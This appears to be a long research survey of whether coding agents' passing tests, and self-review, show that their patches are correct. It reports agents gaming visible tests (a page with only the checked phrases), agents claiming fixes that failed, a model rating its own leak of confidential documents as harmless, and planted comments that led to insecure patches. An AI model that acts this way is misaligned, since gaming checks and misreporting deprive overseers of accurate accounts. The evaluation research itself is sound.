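An agent cannot work towards tests it never runs, so a team could keep some back for a final decision. *SpecBench* (2026) does this with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests use the features in combination. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

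The hidden tests exposed a problem that the visible ones had missed. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap between the two sets of results as reward hacking, but an honest agent that is poor at combining features would also produce a gap. Either way, the team learns only that the work is unfinished. If the team sends the failures back and lets the agent try again, the agent can start working towards the hidden tests as well.

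Hidden tests can also reveal their answers. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a later trial in which agents rebuilt existing applications, the messages from failed hidden tests could contain the exact expected text. One visible test checked only whether three phrases appeared on a page, and the agent built a page with those phrases and no working features, although users could create and edit records in the original.

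Keeping the table tests secret until the end might not have exposed an unused library either, because tests that operated the agent's own demo could pass without touching the library. The acceptance test has to use the library from a program that the agent did not write. The researchers built such programs for the six runs without tests. Each took 1,240 to 3,392 lines of code, partly because every agent had organised its library differently. A team could reduce this work by specifying in advance exactly how other programs will call the library.

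Withholding the tests has a drawback too, since the agents that worked without them missed at least 33 behaviours. Ma and colleagues suggest something in between, such as telling the agent only how many tests passed or giving it a single verdict at the end, but they have not tried either. A team that lets its agent run all the tests can still repeat the ablation afterwards by disabling each part of the library and checking that some test fails.

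## Passing patches examined by people and by stronger tests

Researchers have also checked large numbers of passing patches, by hand or with stronger tests, to see how many were right. They call a patch plausible if it passes every test used to check it, and correct if it removes the fault. Long before language models wrote patches, many automatic repairs were plausible but incorrect.

### Repairs that deleted the problem

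Early repair programs tried many small edits to a faulty program, ran the tests after each, and kept the edits that passed. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of three such programs:

| Repair program | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
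|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

More than half of the reported repairs were not even plausible. Some of the original acceptance tests checked only that the repaired program ended with exit code 0, whatever it printed. For every wrong patch, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault. However, 36 of the 105 defects were not fair targets because they were deliberate changes in behaviour rather than bugs.

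Most of the plausible patches removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110, 104 had the same effect as deleting a line or block of code, or making a function stop early. If a program crashes in a feature that few tests use, deleting the feature stops the crash and the tests pass. Some of these deletions also removed security checks. To illustrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair program that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the programs it was compared with.

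When GenProg was rerun with tests that exposed its wrong patches, it produced no patches. The stronger tests rejected the wrong ones, but GenProg's small edits could seldom produce a correct one.

Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues gave the repair programs one set of tests and judged the resulting patches with another (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). Researchers now use hidden tests to evaluate agents in much the same way. The study used 998 faulty solutions to six short exercises from a beginners' programming course. The course instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment, and a tool had generated the other to cover every branch of a reference solution.

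The patches were unlikely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair programs were as likely to break a test as to fix one. Test suites that exercised more of the code led to better patches. The students' own repairs also did better on the tests they could check against than on the held-out ones, and the repair programs did no worse than the students. The exercises were 13 to 24 lines long, so the experiment gives little evidence about large programs.

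### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Language models can write new logic as well as delete old code, so their passing patches might be better. For a study of this question published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who look after a project and decide which changes to accept. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest.

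The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31, which METR added, had failed. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it.

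METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% this time. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad, and METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches were accepted for 34% of the tasks would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test score, with a standard error of 2.7. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for their inconsistency. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, and the maintainers accepted somewhat under 40% of the passing patches.

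The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could easily be 13 points too high or too low, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. By a rough calculation, the gap would be about 17 points if the true rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the agents look worse.

The gap also doesn't measure how often passing code is broken. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Only rejections for broken function are false greens. At the shop, one reviewer might reject the timeout patch because it puts the number thirty in the program instead of the settings file. Another might check what else uses the timeout and find that refunds do.

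METR also asked the maintainers to rate, as a percentage, how close each patch was to one they would accept. If every passing patch rated at 80% or more counts as a success, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About a third of the gap therefore came from patches that the maintainers thought were nearly ready.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

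The review differed from ordinary work in several ways. A human contributor would have had a chance to respond to comments, but the agents had only one attempt, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers had no continuous integration to run the projects' tests, although METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic check. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

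All the patches came from one harness and from models released by late 2025, and METR warns that newer models might perform differently. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this difference is weak. For only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Adding tests that wrong patches fail

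Stronger tests can check far more patches than four maintainers can review, and their results don't depend on code style. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran these on the human fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

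One task required seaborn, a library for drawing charts, to handle missing values when fitting a curve to points. The original test removed values from both the horizontal and the vertical coordinates. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list of coordinates separately, then stopped with an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when a value was missing from only one list.

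The extra tests exposed weak test suites in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 passing patches for those tasks, 92 were wrong. *UTBoost* also found faults in the program that reads the test log. For example, when a test's entry ran over two lines, the program could mistake a comment for the test's name. Correcting such faults revealed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes.

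Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further with the same lead author. They took 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and strengthened the tests in three steps:

1. A language model wrote new tests from the issue, the human repair and the existing tests, then loosened any that depended on details of the human repair.
2. A program found the lines of code that the repair could affect, and the model wrote tests for those that no test had run.
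3. The model wrote mutants, which are slightly altered versions of the human repair. When a faulty mutant passed all the tests, the model wrote another test to reject it.

The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, while *UTBoost*'s tests rejected 105 of the same patches. The new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

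Running more of the code helped much less than trying wrong versions of it, called mutants. The tests from step 1 caught wrong patches in 190 tasks. Covering more lines in step 2 raised this to only 198, and using mutants raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault changes.

These figures also give an estimate of how often a wrong patch passes SWE-bench's tests. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, and 8,857 passed both the old and the new tests. If those are the correct patches, the other 6,143 were wrong, and 2,184 of the wrong ones, or about 36%, passed the old tests. That rate is between the 10% for the strong test suite imagined for the payment service and the 70% for the weak one. If every correct patch passes, the likelihood ratio of a green result is about 2.8, compared with about 1.1 for agents' own tests in the study by Wang and colleagues.

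The estimate depends on the new tests being correct. Yu and colleagues read all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the human repair. They corrected these tests before reporting their results. Excluding those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Even a test they kept can be debatable. One task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix first converts the password to text, but 25 agents' patches did not. These patches passed the original test, which used a text password, and failed a new one that used a number. The patches do behave differently from the human fix, but the task summary contains no mention of numeric passwords, and a maintainer might not care about them.

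SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests were no better. On 150 of its tasks, the same method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. However, an agent can't use the method in its current form on a new problem, because the method requires a correct repair to start from.

### Expert review of security patches

A security patch has to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, so passing a fixed set of attacks is particularly weak evidence that the patch is complete. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 353 programs with planted security holes to repair. Hidden tests then attacked each repaired program and checked that its normal functions still worked.

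The researchers reviewed one patch per task. They had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each patch from 0 to 100 in two separate calls, with a correct repair for reference. If the two ratings differed by more than 20 points, a security expert judged the patch. The expert received 41 patches and judged 29 incomplete. The review included 100 patches that had passed every test, and eight of them were among those 29.

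Eight in 100 is best read as a minimum. The expert judged 12 patches complete, so even counting all eight incomplete ones, the expert reviewed at most 20 of the 100 passing patches. The two ratings roughly agreed on the other 80 or more, and no expert checked those. Two calls to the same model may well miss the same gap, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for why separate programmers make the same mistakes. A patch that received two low ratings may also have been incomplete, but it would not be counted among the eight.

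### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a patch that is right. OpenAI looked for this in 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
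| The tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions |
| The tests demand behaviour that the task does not ask for | 18.8% | The human patch fixed three problems with one mathematical function, and the task describes only one of them |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The sample consisted of tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests should be most common, so 59.4% can't be taken as the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks outside the sample.

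METR's 31 failed patches provide a small check on whether tests reject valid patches. They covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one task. This is compatible with the evidence of unfair tests, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

A model can also pass unfair tests partly because of what it read in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from Django's release notes.

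OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Most of the faults were again overly strict tests or incomplete task descriptions, but some tests covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

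Those shares are far lower than in *SWE-ABS*, which caught a wrong patch in half of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Both the benchmarks and the methods differ. OpenAI's reviewers examined only flagged tasks and had to notice what a test left out, whereas *SWE-ABS* tried thousands of patches. Missing tests are probably easier to find by running wrong code than by reading the tests.

### A flush in the wrong place

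One case from Django shows how a reasonable-looking test can pass for the wrong reason. Django's command-line tools print through a wrapper object that passes text to the real output stream. The stream may hold text for a while, and a program calls `flush()` to send it at once. In this bug, calling `flush()` on the wrapper did not flush the stream.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave the bug to two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. The official test replaces the real stream with a stand-in that records whether anything has called its `flush()`. In outline, it has four lines:

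```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Before the repair, the `flush()` call on the second line never reaches the stand-in, so the last line fails. The official repair makes the wrapper pass that call on to the stand-in. Qwen's patch instead flushed the stream after every write and did not fix the wrapper's own `flush()`. With that patch, the first and third lines each flush the stand-in, and the second does nothing. The test still passes because the last line checks only whether a flush ever happened. Gao traced the calls and confirmed that both flushes came from the writes.

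To separate the two operations, Gao cleared the stand-in's record after the first write and then called `flush()` on the wrapper. With Qwen's patch, the call never reached the stand-in. A user might never notice this, because every write had already sent its text out. More obviously, the patch raised an error when writing to an output object that had no `flush()`, which Django had previously accepted.

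| Version | Official test | Wrapper's `flush()` reaches the stream | Output object without `flush()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Fails | No | Works |
| Official repair | Passes | Yes | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | No | Raises an error |
| Devstral's patches | Pass | Yes | Works |

The official test fails before each of these repairs and passes after it, so its results don't distinguish Qwen's patch from Devstral's. Qwen produced the same patch in two runs and reported both times that the bug was fixed.

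Another weakness is that the official repair still passes if the test's second line is deleted, even though the test then never calls the function it is supposed to check. This is probably because Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it at the end of the command. In a version of the test that kept the wrapper alive, that final flush did not happen, and the test failed without the explicit call. A better test would clear the record just before calling `flush()` and check it immediately afterwards.

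Most of the other wrong repairs that Gao examined were easier to find. In one pytest task, both models changed a search for warnings so that it matched the requested type but no longer its subtypes. Their patches passed the two tests the models had to run but failed other tests already in the project's wider test suite.

### Edits that stop the tests from starting

An agent's edit can also break the program that runs the tests. In another Django task, Devstral's edit to `call_command`, the function that starts Django's commands, used a name it had not imported. Django's test runner calls the same function before running any tests, so both requested test suites stopped without a result. Devstral still reported that the bug was fixed. Three Qwen attempts at the task also prevented the test runner from starting, but Qwen did not claim success.

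Gao then let the runner start with the original function and put each agent's version back before the tests began. All four versions failed the tests. The missing result had hidden these failures, so correcting the import alone would not have fixed the bug.

Something similar happened in pytest, which uses its own code to run its tests. Qwen deleted the return statement from a function next to the one it was meant to repair, so pytest could no longer start. When Gao restored that line, the three regression tests passed but the test for the original bug failed. Again, Qwen did not claim to have finished.

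The study covers 31 tasks that Gao chose because they suited questions of this kind, so it can't show how often agents break their own test runner. The fault is easy to detect if the harness requires a result for every requested test, as SWE-bench's scoring program does. A Stop hook that blocks on any non-zero exit code would also have stopped Devstral's report, if the runner returned such a code when it crashed.

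## When a model reviews its own work

Where tests are missing or weak, a reviewer can still read a patch and judge whether it looks right. Asking the model that wrote the patch takes the least extra work, because it has already processed the code and the user only has to add a question such as "is this patch correct?" to the conversation. Anthropic advises using a fresh context instead, on the assumption that a model judges its own work too kindly. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving a model the same work twice, presented once as its own and once as somebody else's.

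### The same patch in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the main coding experiment, they chose SWE-bench issues that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model received the issue and the relevant files and wrote a patch, and SWE-bench's tests determined whether the patch was right. The model also rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, from reading alone, in three settings:

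- **Fresh context:** the patch is in the user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- **Next turn:** the patch appears in the conversation as the model's previous message, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response that produced the patch.

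These differences look small, but they matter a great deal to a team that accepts or rejects patches by their ratings. As a rough calculation, assume that the ratings of passing and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, and that the team sets its threshold to accept 95% of passing patches:

| Where GPT-5 rates its own patch | AUROC | Failing patches accepted | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
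|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 5% | 19 |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 37% | 2.6 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 46% | 2.0 |

By this estimate, an approval in a fresh context would be stronger evidence than a pass from the strong test suite in the hypothetical payment service (ratio 9.5). An approval in the same turn would be only slightly stronger evidence than a pass from the weak suite (ratio 1.4).

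The drop is probably more reliable than the 0.99 itself, which is remarkably high for a reviewer that only reads the code. The AUROC is calculated across patches for different issues, so a model could score fairly well by recognising which issues are difficult and rating their patches low, without finding the mistake in any of them.

Most of the inflation was in the ratings of wrong patches. Ratings of correct patches rose less, perhaps because they were already high. The bias also affected judgments about security. In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues added code comments that appeared to come from a maintainer and led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged the patch as its own work.

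Ratings changed most in simulated office work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

### Why tests on other people's code mislead

Telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues showed models an insecure patch in a fresh context and said that the model had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about its origin. Each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point across the three conditions. The large shifts appeared only when the patch was in the model's own turns of the conversation.

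The researchers also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of its code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

The patch's position in the conversation doesn't fully explain the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in conversations that presented them as Claude's own work, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, whether the rating came in the same turn as the patch or the next. If position alone caused the bias, AUROC should have fallen here too. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise answers they actually produced, but they have not found the mechanism.

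A fair test of a self-reviewer has to use patches that the model has just written. If a developer tests it on patches by people or other models, the results can be too optimistic, even when the conversation presents those patches as the model's own. The reviewer might reach an AUROC of 0.99 in that test but only 0.89 on patches it actually wrote. A threshold chosen from the test would also let through many more of the model's own mistakes than the developer expected.

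The bias was missing for some models in some settings, and it was weaker and less consistent when models answered questions instead of writing code. It sometimes appeared with other authors' work too, including in the computer-use scenarios. The conversations were short and each patch was the result of a single step, so this experiment can't show whether an agent that has edited and tested a program for hours would be more biased or less.

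### Correcting the user but not itself

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found a similar asymmetry in how models correct mistakes. Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 equals 3 when it came from the user but not when it appeared in the model's own answer.

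Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake ÷ accuracy after the user's mistake)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after the user's mistake and 21% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.21 ÷ 0.60 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. The mistakes ranged from errors in trivial sums to errors taken from real solutions to mathematics problems.

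These models were often able to correct themselves but did not start doing so. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary chat datasets Tsui examined, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "hmm" that marks a change of mind. Examples written by reasoning models contain many of these words, and training one small model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

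Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own mistakes than the user's. Many coding agents now use such models, so the 64.5% figure doesn't apply to them. The ability to self-correct may also be more common in ordinary models than Tsui's average suggests. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of various open models. The models often corrected these errors, even without training for long reasoning.

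A model that corrects itself while working may still judge its finished work too leniently. Tsui measured whether models corrected themselves as they continued an answer, while Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished work. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, among other models, even though both can reason before they answer.

### When a second look made answers worse

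Early results on self-review were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. The models had no tools and no outside information. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell:

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
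|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 of the questions, so its drop after two reviews amounts to 13 answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell far more on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single review. The wrong options were often plausible, and the request to look for problems may have pushed the model to switch to one of them.

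Earlier studies, including *Reflexion*, had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. In those cases, the researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, so a review could never make a correct answer wrong. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

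Tests can partly replace the answer key for a coding agent, because it can use the results to decide whether to keep working or stop. This is a good reason to expect more from a loop of edits and tests than from simply asking the agent to reconsider. But the results are only as reliable as the tests, and the tests that agents write are often poor.

Huang and colleagues also compared self-review with other ways of using the same number of responses. They had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers over two rounds. This took nine responses per question and reached 83.0% on GSM8K. Taking the majority answer from nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

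The models in these experiments are three years old. Later models learned to correct themselves before giving their first answer, and agents can run the code they are reviewing. Researchers have since tried giving coding agents much more detailed review instructions.

### Telling the agent to assume it is wrong

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, gave the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. When the agent submitted a patch, the harness added a message that told it to assume the patch was wrong and to act as a hostile reviewer of its own work. The agent had to:

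1. work out the right result from the issue before looking again at what the patch produced;
2. check that the patch removed the cause of the fault and did not just hide a symptom;
3. write tests intended to break the patch;
4. go through a long list of edge cases, such as empty inputs and boundary values;
5. look for regressions and leftover debugging code.

The message also included a warning never to take the expected result from the code's current output. The agent could revise its patch during an audit, and each patch went through up to three audits.

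The agent solved 184 tasks with the audits and 189 in a single attempt without them. The difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the audits did harm, but the agent took 4.6 times as many steps with them for no visible benefit. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. Over the whole process, the agent edited an average of 1.1 different places per task. If its first guess about the location of the fault was wrong, the audits seldom led it to edit elsewhere.

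Mohsin and colleagues got better results from a procedure that relies less on the agent's opinion of its patch. The agent writes a script that reproduces the fault, and the harness runs it with and without the patch. If the script passes both times, it never reproduced the fault, so the patch gets no credit and the harness drops that location from the search. With this procedure, the agent solved 264 tasks in fewer steps than the audits took.

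Part of the improvement came from trying up to eight combinations of location and approach. To separate the effects, the researchers removed one component at a time:

| Version of the procedure | Tasks solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 264 |
| Without the project's own tests and the check that the script runs the changed lines | 261 |
| Without dropping failed locations | 256 |
| With four combinations instead of eight | 246 |
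| Without the run on unpatched code | 237 |

Running the tests on unpatched code contributed the most, but the agents that Wang and colleagues studied rarely did this before dismissing a failing test.

Training also changed how the agent checked its work. Before training, the median test the model wrote for its own patch contained no assertions, the statements that compare an actual result with the expected one. Such a test can catch little besides a crash. Mohsin and colleagues first trained the model on records of earlier repairs, then rewarded it for correct patches and for tests that rejected faulty versions of its patches. After this training, the median test had 11 assertions.

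The researchers then ran the model's tests on a fixed collection of patches from several systems. Training reduced the share of wrong patches that passed from 30.0% to 12.6%, and raised the share of correct patches that passed from 68.0% to 80.0%. A correct patch was therefore about 6.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, up from about 2.3 times before training. This ratio may be lower for the model's own patches, because the same misreading can affect both the patch and the test.

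Some developers report that extra checking made results worse. In *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job*, Dudek tried seven ways of getting an agent to follow general rules for an application, such as asking for confirmation before deleting anything. Every version that told the agent to verify each behaviour scored below his best. The worst got 1.4 out of 10, compared with 1.82 with no special instruction. In 18 further experiments on prompt wording, mandatory self-checks had no effect or lowered the score. He doesn't explain how he scored the work or whether he repeated any run, so the 0.42-point difference may be noise.

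### A second pass over 500 patches

A stronger model might benefit more from reviewing its own work. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write patches for the same 500 tasks and then review them using procedures the researchers had developed for formal proofs. The model examined each patch's assumptions and traced how the code would run, under instructions not to run tests.

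The review repaired eight patches and broke two, raising the number that passed the benchmark from 407 to 413. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. The researchers did not compare this review with an ordinary request for review, so even a real improvement might come from the extra time alone.

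In one of the broken patches, for the mathematics library SymPy, the revised code read a variable before giving it a value, an error that running the code on the reported case would have exposed. In the other, for Sphinx, the model removed part of a working repair during its review. Both revised patches still passed all the pass-to-pass tests and failed only the hidden tests of the repair itself.

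The benchmark may also have missed some benefits of the review. The review changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after it, and Zhai and colleagues think that 60 of those changes may have fixed real faults. Running the code supported this in nine cases and left three unclear, but nobody had run the other 48. Given the results of *SWE-ABS*, it would not be surprising if passing patches had real faults.

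A smaller trial with Claude Opus 4.8 did include an ordinary review for comparison. The first patches passed on 33 of 44 tasks. After a review with the special procedures, 33 still passed, and after an ordinary review, 32 did. The special review took 828 seconds on average and the ordinary one 597. With only 11 failing patches to repair, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. Both reviews also continued the conversation in which Claude had written the patch, much like the next-turn setting that weakened GPT-5's ratings.

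### Leaving correct code alone

A reviewer also has to recognise when nothing needs changing. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested this on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks after applying the human-written fix. The agents still received the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing except, optionally, tests and documentation. Five models, each in its usual harness, made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The agents hadn't written the code, so bias towards their own work can't explain the result.

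Some agents never tried to reproduce the bug. Others discovered that it was already fixed and edited the program anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training on tasks that always require a change. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini, but the instructions did:

| Instruction | Left correct code alone: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Left correct code alone: GPT-5.4 mini |
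|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or make no change | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first had no effect on Claude's performance and made GPT-5.4 mini's worse. The agents improved only when the instruction also said that making no change was acceptable. This addition did not reduce the share of ordinary, unrepaired bugs that they fixed.

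The researchers then tried the last instruction on 150 programs that a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had repaired wrongly or incompletely, so the agents should have kept working. With only the bug report, Claude wrongly made no change in 70.7% of cases. With the instruction, this rose to 81.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

These figures suggest that an agent's decision to leave the code alone was almost no evidence that the code was right. With the last instruction, Claude left 80.5% of the correct programs alone and 81.3% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about one. The ratio was no better with the bug report alone. The comparison is inexact because the 150 tasks were harder than average, and agents solved only about a quarter of them even when starting from the original faulty code. Still, the instruction seems to have made the agents less willing to edit without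 making them better at telling a good repair from a bad one.

### What a fresh context leaves in place

Moving a patch to a new session is an easy way to remove the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. But it gives the reviewer no new information, and a model that misread an issue once may misread it again.

Tsui tested this with real errors that models had made in mathematics and factual answers and left uncorrected. Tsui showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models therefore knew enough to catch at least that many, but they missed most of the errors even without signs that they had written them. A model reviewing code may do better because it can run the program.

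A reviewer can look much better at finding planted mistakes than it would at finding its own. Zhai and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol audit 24 programs, each packaged with a formal specification and valid proofs. Half of the packages contained a planted defect, such as a rule that bypassed the faulty program and supplied the specified result. The model found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. By contrast, GPT-5.5's second pass repaired only eight of its own 93 failing patches. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and some of the 93 may have failed unfair tests. Still, a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to catch because they often begin with a misunderstanding, and a planted defect need not match anything the model misunderstands.

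In the payment service, a new session could reasonably approve the longer timeout, because the complaint about checkout errors gives no reason to check refunds. A different model might check them, but only if it doesn't make the same assumption about the problem.

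## When someone else reviews the change

Getting a different model to review a patch now takes little effort. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) mentions an official OpenAI plugin that lets Claude Code call Codex for a review. Researchers have begun to test whether this catches more mistakes than a fresh session of the model that wrote the patch.

### Ten ways of looking for 150 errors

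*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the work with reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece, such as a false statement, an inconsistency or a missing function. Each reviewer listed the faults it found, and a program matched the lists against the 150 planted errors. Song tried ten forms of review three times on each piece, for 900 review sessions.

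| Reviewer | What it saw besides the work | Planted errors caught | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | The conversation and its first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, new session | Nothing | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Claude, subagent in a new session | The original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
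| GPT-5.4 | The original request | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nothing | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The original request | 24.9% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The original request | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Every kind of reviewer missed at least 60% of the errors on average. Claude did not catch more of them in a new session, although Khullar and colleagues had found that models judge their own patches too leniently within the same conversation. That bias may matter less here because Claude had planted the errors in other sessions, so it was not reconsidering decisions it had made in good faith.

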